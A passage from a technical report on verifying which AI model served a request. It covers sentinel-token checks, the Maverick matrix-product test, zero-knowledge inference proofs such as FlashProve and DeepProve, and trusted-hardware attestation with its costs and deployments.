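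The customer inserts a few test tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt. An attention mask prevents the sentinels and the real text from affecting each other. The provider returns encrypted logits for every position. The customer decrypts them and compares the sentinels' logits with values that a trusted party computed in advance with the right model. Because the provider can't tell which positions hold sentinels, it can't run the right model only on the sentinels.

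Three sentinels separated honest from dishonest runs in tests on small Llama and Qwen models. Pal and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the returned and expected logits. The total was at most 10.9 for honest runs and at least 3,499 for 8-bit copies. Even one step of further training on a single text raised it to at least 471.

The main weakness is that a provider can skip some positions. With a 100-token prompt and three sentinels, a provider that skips one random position escapes detection 97% of the time, though it saves only about 1% of the work. A provider that skips half the positions escapes about one time in eight. Because the customer chooses new positions for each generated token, a provider that keeps skipping half would almost certainly be caught within a few dozen tokens.

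Pal and colleagues report that a second protocol, which adds noise, was about 15 times as fast as zkLLM for one forward pass of Llama-2-7B. Based on Anchuri and colleagues' timing of zkLLM, the protocol would still take about 26 seconds per token. The check therefore adds little running time only for customers who would use encrypted inference anyway.

### Checking every matrix product

A protocol from September 2026 checks every large matrix product in a run, with almost no extra work for the provider. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, designed it for open models on weak computers. (It is unrelated to the Llama 4 model of the same name.)

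When a model generates a token, each of these products multiplies a weight matrix M by a single vector x. Freivalds' test doesn't help directly, because testing y = Mx requires computing rᵀM, which takes as much work as Mx. Choosing an r with only 31 nonzero entries would take much less work, since the customer would need only 31 rows of M, but the test would miss a single wrong entry in a y of 4,096 entries more than 99% of the time.

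Maverick solves this with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many entries. Before the first request, someone computes Q = GᵀM, where the matrix G defines the code. In one of Merbaum and colleagues' setups, changing even one entry of y changes at least half the entries of Gᵀy. The customer's computer picks a random vector e with 31 nonzero entries and tests whether

(eᵀQ)x = eᵀ(Gᵀy).

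The chance that all 31 entries miss the error is at most 2^−31, and the chance that the errors they hit cancel out is about the same. A false product therefore passes one test with a probability of at most about one in a billion, and two independent tests with a probability of at most about one in 10¹⁸. This bound doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption.

In the verification-only mode, the provider runs the whole model and sends the result of every matrix product. The customer's computer does the less computationally demanding steps in between, such as normalization and attention, to work out the input to the next product. Its results must match the provider's bit for bit, so Merbaum and colleagues built these steps entirely from basic operations that the IEEE 754 standard defines exactly. The matrix products use integers, and the provider serves this integer version, so the check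 covers the model that produced the answer. Converting the models to integer products changed a standard measure of how well they predict text by at most 0.2%.

A laptop without a separate GPU generated and checked about 8 tokens per second from Qwen3-32B. Running the model on the laptop alone took close to an hour for 128 tokens. The network limited the speed, because the provider sent about 13.8 megabytes per generated token. The laptop also needs the results for every token of the prompt, so a 1,000-token loan application would require a download of roughly 14 gigabytes, which would take nearly two minutes on the 1-gigabit connection used in the tests. A desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU avoided this download by processing the prompt itself.

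The customer must also keep e secret, because a provider that knew it could construct false products that pass the check. If the customer reuses the same secret vectors, it needs to store only 1.65 gigabytes for Qwen3-32B. To choose new vectors with little computation, it needs a copy of Q, which takes up 256 gigabytes.

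## Cryptographic proofs of inference

Merbaum and colleagues' protocol needs public weights, and the customer may have to download megabytes of results for each token. With a cryptographic proof, the company that hosts the lender's model can keep the weights secret and send one file for each answer, which anyone can check without contacting the company. But producing the file takes far more computation than producing the answer.

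The main systems work in roughly the same way. The provider commits to the weights and writes the forward pass as equations over a finite field. It proves the matrix products with a method called sum-check and most other operations with lookup tables. Both methods reduce long calculations to a few claims about committed numbers. The provider proves these claims by opening its commitments at random points. A hash function replaces the verifier's random choices, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages.

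### Turning a forward pass into equations

Arithmetic in a finite field has no rounding, so the provider first converts the model to integers. Each entry of a matrix product is then already an equation, cᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖbₖⱼ. Rounding has to become an equation too. In the format that *NanoZK* uses, 0.3 is 9,830/32,768, so 0.3 × 0.3 has a numerator of 9,830² = 96,628,900 and a denominator of 32,768². To return to the original format, the software divides the numerator by 32,768 and drops the remainder:

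96,628,900 = 2,948 × 32,768 + 28,836.

The prover supplies the quotient and the remainder. The proof must show that the equation holds and that the remainder lies between 0 and 32,767. Without the second condition, the prover could pick any quotient and solve the equation for the remainder.

Other operations use the same idea. To divide a by b, the prover supplies the result c and proves that a = b·c. To show that a token has the highest logit, the prover can subtract every other logit from that token's logit and prove that no difference is negative.

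### Sum-check on a 2 × 2 matrix product

To run Freivalds' test, the verifier needs both matrices. Sum-check, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in 1990, needs only one value from each. It treats a matrix M as a polynomial:

M̃(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)M₀₀ + (1 − x)y·M₀₁ + x(1 − y)M₁₀ + xy·M₁₁.

When x and y are 0 or 1, three of the terms vanish and the formula gives the entry in row x and column y. It also gives a value for every other x and y in the field. If C = AB, the polynomials satisfy

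C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0)·B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1)·B̃(1, y).

When x and y are 0 or 1, this is the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices. Both sides are linear in x and in y, so if they agree in those four cases they agree everywhere.

Take the matrices from the example of Freivalds' test, and let A hold activations and B hold weights:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |    false C = | 19  22 |
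    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |              | 43  51 |
```

The field has p = 101, so every result becomes its remainder after division by 101. The table shows an honest run and a dishonest one with the same random choices.

| Step | True product | False product |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier draws x = 2 and y = 3 and computes C̃(2, 3) | 100 | 106, which becomes 5 |
| The prover sends a polynomial that should equal Ã(2, k)·B̃(k, 3) | 2k² + 18k + 40 | 3k² + 23k + 40 |
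| The verifier adds its values at k = 0 and k = 1 | 40 + 60 = 100, as required | 40 + 66 = 106, which becomes 5, as required |
| The verifier draws k = 10 and evaluates the polynomial | 420, which becomes 16 | 570, which becomes 65 |
| The verifier compares this with Ã(2, 10)·B̃(10, 3) = 15 × 28, which becomes 16 | Accept | Reject |

A dishonest prover can't send the true polynomial, because that polynomial's values add up to 100 instead of 5. It has to invent one whose values add up to 5 before it learns k. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. These two agree only at k = 0 and k = 96, so the last step fails to detect the error with a probability of 2/101. The verifier also misses the error if it draws 0 for x or y, because the false entry then has no effect on C̃. The total soundness error is just under 4/101, or about 4%. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, it would be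 less than 2 × 10^−18.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, k has 12 binary digits, so the protocol takes 12 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one digit and the verifier replaces that digit with a random number, which halves the number of terms in the sum. The prover sends about 36 numbers in total, although each matrix has nearly 17 million entries. Thaler explains that the prover's extra work grows with n², while the product takes n³ multiplications.

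The verifier still needs Ã(2, 10) = 15 and B̃(10, 3) = 28. The 28 depends only on the weights, so the provider proves it by opening the model commitment. The 15 depends on the activations, which are the output of an earlier operation, so the verifier can check it with another sum-check on that operation. The verifier can work back this way from the output to the prompt, which it knows. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, runs about 2,000 sum-checks for each inference.

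### Lookup tables for the other functions

Functions such as the exponential have no exact formula in additions and multiplications. Provers replace them with public lookup tables and prove that each input-output pair in the trace is a row of the table. NanoZK's tables have 65,536 rows, and the one for exponentials covers inputs from −8 to 8. In small models, using these tables changed a standard measure of text prediction by less than 0.0001, but Yoon and colleagues found that a coarse table can degrade a large model much more.

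A forward pass can need millions of lookups, so the proof checks them all at once. Suppose a table halves a number and rounds down, with the rows 0→0, 1→0, 2→1 and 3→1. After the prover has committed to its lookups, the verifier draws a random number, say 10, and turns each row into input + 10 × output. The four rows become 0, 1, 12 and 13. If the prover looked up 3, then 2, then 3 again, its lookups become 13, 12 and 13. In one common method, the prover also states how many times it used each row, and the verifier checks that

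1/(X − 13) + 1/(X − 12) + 1/(X − 13) = 2/(X − 13) + 1/(X − 12)

at a random X. The left side comes from the trace and the right side from the table. If the prover had claimed that half of 3 is 2, the false lookup would become 3 + 20 = 23 and add 1/(X − 23) to the left side. No combination of table rows can produce this term, so the two sides would differ at all but a few values of X. In a large field, the verifier would almost certainly notice.

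Both sides are long sums, so the prover can use sum-check for them too. The same method, with a table of every number from 0 to 32,767, proves that a remainder lies in that range.

### Opening the commitments and removing the interaction

A plain Merkle tree lets the provider prove the value of a single weight, but B̃(10, 3) depends on every weight in the matrix. The provider therefore uses a polynomial commitment, which binds it to a polynomial and lets it prove the polynomial's value at any point.

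In a typical hash-based design, the provider encodes the weights with an error-correcting code and publishes the Merkle root of the encoding. To prove a value, the provider repeatedly folds the data in half, replacing each pair of entries u and v with (1 − r)u + rv, where r is a random number from the verifier. For example, folding the two rows of A with r = 2 gives (5, 6). Twenty foldings reduce a million numbers to one. The provider commits to each folded version and opens random positions so the verifier can check that each version follows from the one before. These spot checks are very likely to find any false value because the code spreads it over a large share of the positions.

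The kind of commitment strongly affects proof size. NanoZK uses elliptic curves, and its proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes, but a large quantum computer could break this cryptography. FlashProve uses hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers, but its proofs are megabytes in size because each opened position needs its own path of hashes.

The prover uses the Fiat–Shamir transformation to remove the interaction. In the example, it would hash the commitments, the prompt and the claimed product to get x and y, then add its polynomial to the data and hash everything again to get k. Because the field has only 101 numbers, a dishonest prover could find a false polynomial that passes after about 25 attempts. Practical systems therefore draw their challenges from a much larger set.

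### The cost record

Published speeds are hard to compare because the systems cover different parts of inference. zkLLM (2024) took about 15 minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, according to dcolley's *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026). zkGPT (2025) proved computations at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, on a processor with 32 threads. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues write in *DeepProve* (2026) that zkLLM covered only specific components, such as softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities), and that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token. Their system covers every token the model generates.

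| System | What it proved | Prover's hardware | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024), timed by Anchuri and colleagues | One forward pass of Llama-2-7B | A consumer GPU | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| NanoZK (2026) | One block of a small test model, 128 numbers wide | One CPU | 94 seconds | About 2 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | All generated tokens, GPT-2 | One machine | 174 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
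| DeepProve (2026) | All generated tokens, Gemma 3 | One machine | 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| VerInf (2026) | 1,000 tokens through Llama 4 Maverick | One DGX Spark, a desktop computer from NVIDIA | 14.3 hours | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores |
| FlashProve (2026) | A 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 and 24 CPU cores | 58 seconds alone, or about 9 in a batch of 24 | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

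NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, so several machines can work on one answer. Its measurements cover only sizes well below a real language model's. GPT-2's smallest version is 768 numbers wide, and the estimate of about 14 minutes to prove its 12 layers is a projection for a GPU that the author didn't test. An auditor can choose to check only the layers where errors have the most effect. Checking half of GPT-2's layers this way covers 65% of the model's total sensitivity to errors, compared with 54% for a random half. A provider that knew which layers the auditor would skip could cheat in those, so the full guarantee requires checking every layer.

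With DeepProve, the provider generates the answer normally, then proves that each token in the finished text is the right one given the tokens before it. This takes less work than proving the generation process step by step. Gailly and colleagues report that this approach made DeepProve 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems. With the work spread over several machines, it reached 1,855 tokens per minute.

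Until late 2026, the largest proved model was Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Meta. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that VerInf had produced the only proof for it before FlashProve. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (凤凰网, 2026), a detailed account of FlashProve's technical report, states that VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes long and took more time to check than to produce. VerInf showed that a proof of this size was possible, but not yet that it was useful, because Llama 4 Maverick's weights are public and a verifier with suitable hardware could have rerun the 1,000 tokens in far less time.

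The Israeli security company Attestable also announced a proof system on 11 August 2026, along with $20 million of funding. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been considered impossible and that it had solved the problem. In its technical post, the company is more cautious, describing the benchmarks as alpha results on a single H100 and listing two limits it calls temporary. The system has a window of 16,000 tokens and uses integers for matrix products. The window is about 16 times as long as FlashProve's, which would matter for conversations and long documents. 凤凰网 adds that the published tests include Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters.

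### What made FlashProve faster

Anthropic's security research group, the Frontier Red Team, built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. In the first of its two phases, the provider encodes the model's weights and commits to them. This takes about 39 minutes on one H100 and covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), so the setup adds less than a millisecond per request. Customers download about 6.5 megabytes once for each commitment, then 18.78 megabytes for each proof.

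In the second phase, the provider records the trace of a request and proves that every operation in it followed the rules and used the committed weights. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the architecture.

FlashProve's reported speed was about 5,600 times VerInf's, but it ran on an H100, a much more powerful chip than the one in VerInf's DGX Spark. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, identifies three design choices behind the speed. The first is to prove only the calculations that took place, which saves work because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to layers with 128 experts, from which the router picks one for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. A token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. FlashProve also has to prove that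 the router picked the right expert, since a provider could otherwise send every token to an expert of its choice.

The second choice is to prove requests after the model has answered them. Like DeepProve, FlashProve can then process all the tokens of a request in parallel, and it can also combine several requests. The requests in a batch share the data for checking the weight commitment, so the provider doesn't repeat that work for every customer. Proving one request alone takes about 58 seconds, or 17 tokens per second. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request and 110 tokens per second. With 64 requests the speed rises only to 123 tokens per second, and the developers warn that such batches are unreliable on cards with 80 gigabytes of memory.

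FlashProve's third choice is to keep the model's weights in the computer's main memory and load them onto the GPU one segment at a time, discarding each segment after use. The weights take up 232 gigabytes even in a 4-bit format, about three times what an H100 can hold. With this method, a provider needs one H100 and about 290 gigabytes of main memory instead of a rack of GPUs.

Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop should be nearly as fast as a server. Running the model on 1,024 tokens takes about 3.5 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, or about 35 seconds on a processor that does 10¹² a second. A verifier who has the weights would therefore save only about half the time by checking the proof instead of rerunning the model. The main benefit, as with zkLLMPoT, is that the verifier doesn't need the weights.

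### Which tokens a FlashProve proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts all 1,024 tokens in the window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. As 凤凰网 explains, the proof showed that this token had the highest logit in the vocabulary. That would be enough for a loan model that answers "approve" or "reject" in a single token, but not for a score like 0.799, which takes several tokens.

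The team also ran a test in which the proof checked every token of the reply. This did not measurably change the proving time, because the proof already covers the forward pass over the whole window. The proving speed was 39.1 tokens per second when counting only reply tokens, which implies that replies made up about 360 of the 1,024 tokens. That speed is the better one to compare with a service's text-generation speed.

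The overhead also depends on the baseline. The team found that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed to process the same requests on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the highest load tested, when vLLM used its GPUs most efficiently. But vLLM only did prefill in this comparison. Generating text takes three to five times as much GPU time per token as prefill, if Karvonen and colleagues' figures for replay apply here. For a window with 360 generated tokens, the overhead relative to the original service would then be roughly 30 to 40 times instead of 72. This is only a rough estimate, because Karvonen and colleagues measured other models.

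The comparison also involves two versions of the model. vLLM ran an 8-bit floating-point version, while FlashProve started from 4-bit weights published by a third party and converted the model to integers. Their outputs can differ even without sampling. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point model's output gave a boiling time of 7 minutes, while the integer model's gave 8. An honest provider therefore could not prove the 7-minute answer.

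FlashProve is also limited to greedy sampling, so it doesn't cover the random sampling that most chat services use. (FlashProve-Next, Song's later system, covers sampling and checks the floating-point run itself, but with a weaker guarantee.) FlashProve's 1,024-token window has to hold the system prompt, the loan application and the reply, while current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. A short application might fit, but a conversation with an agent would not.

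### Formal proofs and the running code

Claude helped build FlashProve and, according to 杨, did much of the work on the code, tests, and papers, which include a 114-page description of the protocol. People would struggle to find subtle mistakes in all of this, so the team also had to state and prove the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean files make up about 95% of the public repository.

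The Lean proofs show that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge as the Lean files define those terms, but they can't show that the definitions describe the right thing. If the formal description of the model had left out the rule for choosing experts, for instance, every proof could be correct and providers could still use the wrong experts. Someone therefore has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the repository includes an interactive tool to help.

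The release contains a slow reference proof checker in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The team has proved that the Lean checker accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The two checkers gave the same result on every test proof. This is good evidence that they always agree, but not a guarantee, because an attacker would look for a case that the tests didn't include. A lender could use the C++ checker for routine work and the Lean one when a lot depends on the result.

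No part of the program that produces the proofs has been formally verified. Claude wrote the GPU and processor code from the Lean description, and nobody has proved that the code matches the description. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

For a customer, a mistake in the prover's code is less serious than one in the verifier's, because a correct verifier rejects false claims no matter what software produced them. A faulty prover is a bigger risk to the provider. It could produce invalid proofs for correctly computed outputs or leak information about the weights, for example by reusing random numbers that should hide them.

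Batching adds to the provider's risk because the formal proof of zero knowledge so far covers only one request at a time. A provider that wanted the proven guarantee would have to give up batching, which would raise the overhead from 72 to about 450 times the GPU time of prefill.

### Whether anyone would pay for proofs

Users quoted by 凤凰网 asked who would pay so much for a proof. The objection is hard to answer for a busy chat service, because proving every reply would require dozens of additional GPUs for each one that serves customers.

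For a consequential decision such as a loan, the cost of a proof would be small next to the other costs. In a batch of 24, one proof takes 9.3 seconds on an H100. If the chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that proof costs about 0.8 cents, and a proof for a request on its own costs about 5 cents. The factor of 72 is large mainly because the inference itself costs so little.

With FlashProve, the provider answers at once, keeps a complete record of the request, and has other machines produce the proof later, so customers don't have to wait for it. This works for a loan application, where getting the proof a few minutes late does no harm. It is less useful against an attacker who has broken into the provider's server, because by the time a proof fails, the customer may already have run malicious code from the answer, or a secret may already have leaked.

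Proving only a sample of requests reduces GPU time further. Proving 1% of requests would take about 70 to 95% as much GPU time as prefill for all requests, while proving 0.1% would take only 7 to 10% as much. Even the lower rate can deter cheating if the provider has a large enough deposit at stake.

The lender could instead ask for 300 proofs, enough for a 95% chance of finding a false answer if 1% are false. The proofs would take about 46 minutes to generate on one H100 and cost about $2.30 at the same rental price. The lender would download 5.6 gigabytes of proofs and need about an hour and a half to check them on a 24-thread processor.

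Penalizing providers for missing proofs works only if honest ones can prove nearly all of their answers. A provider that serves a floating-point model can't do this with FlashProve if its floating-point and integer versions disagree nearly as often as TinyLlama's did, so a dishonest provider could blame every failed proof on rounding. Sampling therefore resolves the objection about proving overhead only when the provider serves the same integer model that it proves, or when the proof covers the floating-point run.

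According to *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic describes the release as intermediate progress, and no lab, including Anthropic, plans to deploy the system. Proving overhead may continue to fall. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a talk in which Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how the gap between proving and inference had narrowed over two years. The summary describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

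The first paying users may be people who need only a few proofs. An outside evaluator could confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. A software developer could prove that a certain model used a million tokens to search an update for security holes and found none. At 110 tokens per second, this would take about two and a half hours on one H100, though the model could process only 1,024 tokens at a time.

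Anthropic also suggests that governments could use such proofs to enforce limits on the pace of AI development, by having companies show that their chips were serving customers and not training stronger models. The proofs would confirm that the inference took place, but they could not rule out training on other chips.

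## Attestation by trusted hardware

Proving a request with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing it. With trusted hardware, a provider can offer evidence about every request with as little as a few percent more computation, using its usual number formats and chips that cloud companies already rent out. The evidence is a report, signed by the chip, that identifies the software the chip has loaded. The lender therefore has to trust the chip's maker and find out what that software does.

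The attestation report comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, newer ones can protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary software. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has extended the protection to its data-center GPUs, starting with the H100 generation.

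### An attested request, step by step

Suppose the hosting company runs the lender's model in a protected virtual machine. A request then goes through five steps:

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it, beginning with code that the hardware itself measures. The hashes go into a register that software can extend but not overwrite.
2. The program that runs the model creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves the enclave.
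3. The lender's computer sends a nonce. The hardware returns a report that covers the register, the public key and the nonce, signed with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
4. The lender's computer checks the signature, the maker's certificate and the nonce, then compares the register with a value that the software's developer has published.
5. If everything matches, the lender's computer uses the public key to set up an encrypted channel and sends the application through it. The score comes back the same way.

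If the register holds R and the next piece of software has the hash h, the new value is H(R, h). After the firmware, the operating system and the inference program, the register holds

H(H(H(0, h₁), h₂), h₃).

Changing any of the pieces or their order gives a different value, and no later program can restore the expected one. Without the public key, the company could forward a genuine report from one machine and process the application on another.

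The GPU has its own signing key and produces its own report. It releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after the attestation checks succeed (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Hazy Research introduced an early open-source prototype of a private chat with a cloud model, as an unaudited demonstration. By June 2026, Google Cloud was offering open-source software that sets up an attested channel between a client and an inference server, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026).

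An encrypted channel can prove where the score came from only to the lender, because the lender could have invented the transcript. The program could also sign a hash of the application and the score with a key that the attestation report covers, which would give the lender evidence it could show a court.

### How the report identifies the weights

Measuring an enclave's program doesn't necessarily show which model it runs. *Confidential Inference Systems*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design in which the enclave program is a general-purpose loader that contains no weights and can run many models. Two enclaves with identical program measurements could therefore be running different models.

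The loader can hash the weights as it reads them and extend the register with the result. Alternatively, a configuration file that the hardware measures can contain the expected hash, and the loader can reject any weights that don't match. If the weights are on a separate disk, the configuration can hold the root of a Merkle tree over the disk's blocks. Microsoft (2024) describes using a register and disk integrity for applications on its confidential virtual machines. The lender can then compare the hash with the model commitment in its contract. The software has to hash the weights only when it loads them, because the enclave prevents the machine's operator from changing them afterwards.

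In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the model's owner stores the weights in encrypted form, and a separate key service holds the decryption key. The enclave sends this service an attestation report with a temporary public key. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it back. The owner then knows that only approved software can use the weights, but the lender has to take the owner's word for which weights the key decrypts.

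### What the client still has to find out

If the register matches the published value, the lender knows the company loaded the published software. The lender still needs a reason to believe that this software runs the same weights it hashes and can't swap them later. The measurements must also cover the system prompt and the sampling settings. If the program accepts any of these from outside the enclave, the company can change them without changing the report.

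Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which independent parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. A party that controls the build alone could add code that doesn't appear in the source.

Commercial services often fall short of this. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* tests the attestation of several providers every day. In a May 2026 snapshot, only 11 of the 22 listed models returned any evidence, and one of those passed every automated check that the registry required for its type of service.

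The registry also revealed problems that a signature check would miss. Several models from the reseller RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system, and a startup script installed a key that let the operator log in. The hardware had measured the script correctly, so the report was genuine, but the enclave gave no protection against the operator. At another provider, NEAR AI, a client program that compared model names detected that the service had substituted a Qwen model for DeepSeek-V3.1. The registry's developers also warn that they rely on a verification program from the company Phala that read signed results from NVIDIA and Intel without checking the signatures.

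### The right software can give a wrong result

Attestation shows what a machine loaded, but it doesn't show that each answer is correct. In 2025, a compiler bug made Anthropic's servers drop the most probable token. An attestation report would not have revealed the bug, because the servers were running the software the company meant to run. A chip that occasionally makes arithmetic errors would also produce valid reports. An attacker could also take over a program after the hardware has measured it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list bugs in the code that reads incoming data as one way this could happen. Checking a sound proof of the computation, or repeating the computation on a different system, could catch such errors.

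In other respects, attestation covers more of a real service than current proofs do. An enclave has none of FlashProve's limits on length, sampling and number format, so it can run the original floating-point model with random sampling, long conversations and hidden reasoning.

### The cost on current GPUs

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed, and they report that studies of the previous GPU generation in 2024 and 2025 also found a difference of a few percent. Confidential mode does not need to encrypt the GPU's memory, because access controls in the chip keep other software out. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from the encrypted link to the CPU.

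Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with confidential mode on and 3.45 with it off. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 instructions for each round of tokens. The extra 12 or so microseconds per instruction added about 2.2 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Bundling the instructions so that the processor sends one instead of 185 removes most of this delay.

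Yin and Wang attribute the delay in their tests to small data transfers instead. Serving software normally overlaps these transfers with other work, but in confidential mode they have to run one at a time. Turning off vLLM's overlapping scheduler raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a cloud server at a fixed rate of requests. In confidential mode, the first token took 22% longer with one model and 28% longer with the other. They reported throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the lower, confidential throughput. Relative to normal throughput, the drops are 15% and 17%.

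| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two models | One H100 | 15% and 17% |
| Yin and Wang, default vLLM settings | One B300 | 13–28% |
| Yin and Wang, overlapping turned off | One B300 | 9% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard SGLang | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified SGLang | One B200 | About 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned 229-billion-parameter model | Four B200s | 1.5% |
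| Asad and Grunseid, same model | Eight B200s | About 3% |

A well-tuned service can therefore achieve the figure of 1 to 3%, but switching on confidential mode is not enough to reach it. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, so both teams have a commercial interest in the technology. Yin and Wang also ran most of their tests only once.

The loss also depends on the type of request. On eight GPUs, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens but about 1% for answers of 2,048, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt. A lender that sends a long application and gets back a short score would probably see a loss at the high end of this range. Even so, a 14% loss is tiny compared with the overhead of a cryptographic proof.

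### Serving a frontier model

A provider can now run a large model in confidential mode if it fits on one server. Asad and Grunseid served a 397-billion-parameter model on eight B200 GPUs, which together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need 2 terabytes in an 8-bit format, which is too much, but about 1 terabyte in a 4-bit format.

Larger models have to run on several servers, and confidential mode slows the connections between them. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends over encrypted links that carry about 10 gigabytes per second. Inside one server, Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't test inference across servers, but they expect a new standard called TDISP to remove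 the detour through the processors by letting GPUs and network cards join the protected environment directly. The systems they tested didn't support it yet.

On the B300, the server's operator runs Fabric Manager, a program that controls how data travels between the GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that the attestation report covers neither this program nor the routes it sets, so the client cannot use the report to check them.

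The organizers of *AViD Workshop 2026*, held in May, concluded that confidential computing was typically not yet suitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. On the hardware measured in mid-2026, it was therefore not yet practical to serve such a model across many accelerators and give an outside client evidence it could check from end to end.

### Systems in use

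Google already uses attestation in a large distributed service, but the attestations are mostly checked by Google itself. Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models for features that need more computing power than the user's device has. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), requests first reach servers with AMD's enclaves, which pass them on to Google's TPU chips. The TPUs don't have a conventional TEE, but Google describes them as a "hardened" platform with comparable properties.

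*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, explains how a phone establishes trust in a server. The phone's software contains a public key, and a Google key store holds the matching private key. The key store decrypts data for a server only if Google's central scheduling system has issued the server a token. To get a token, the server needs a valid attestation report, which the phone itself does not check.

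This protects users against a rogue employee but not against Google itself, which could issue a token to a modified server. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the TPUs, but a verifier who doesn't trust the provider still needs protection against it. Google publishes hashes of the server programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. The hashes cover programs, so a user can't determine from them which Gemini model answered.

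Apple divides control differently in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for its devices. In June 2026, it announced that it was extending the service from its own data centers to Google's. Apple controls the software, Google runs the machines, and the chips come from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that components that could leak user data must have attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent, append-only list of the hardware and promises to publish all the programs. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes open-source host software that outsiders can inspect. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the service was still in preview.

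With this division, Google would have to defeat another company's protections to read users' data or change the software. Users still depend on Apple to choose the model, since their devices accept any software that Apple approves.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is a set of principles, not a product. Its main purpose is to keep weights and prompts secret, and letting customers verify the program is optional. It also covers who should hold the decryption key. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who took over the model owner's cloud account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. The owner could run the key service on its own machine, which removes this risk but requires difficult engineering. For the most dangerous models, the key would have to stay inside an enclave.

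### Trust in chip makers and their keys

Anyone who steals a key used to sign attestation reports can produce a valid report for software that never ran. The hardware maker can revoke the key once it learns of the theft, but an auditor would then have to doubt older reports signed with it.

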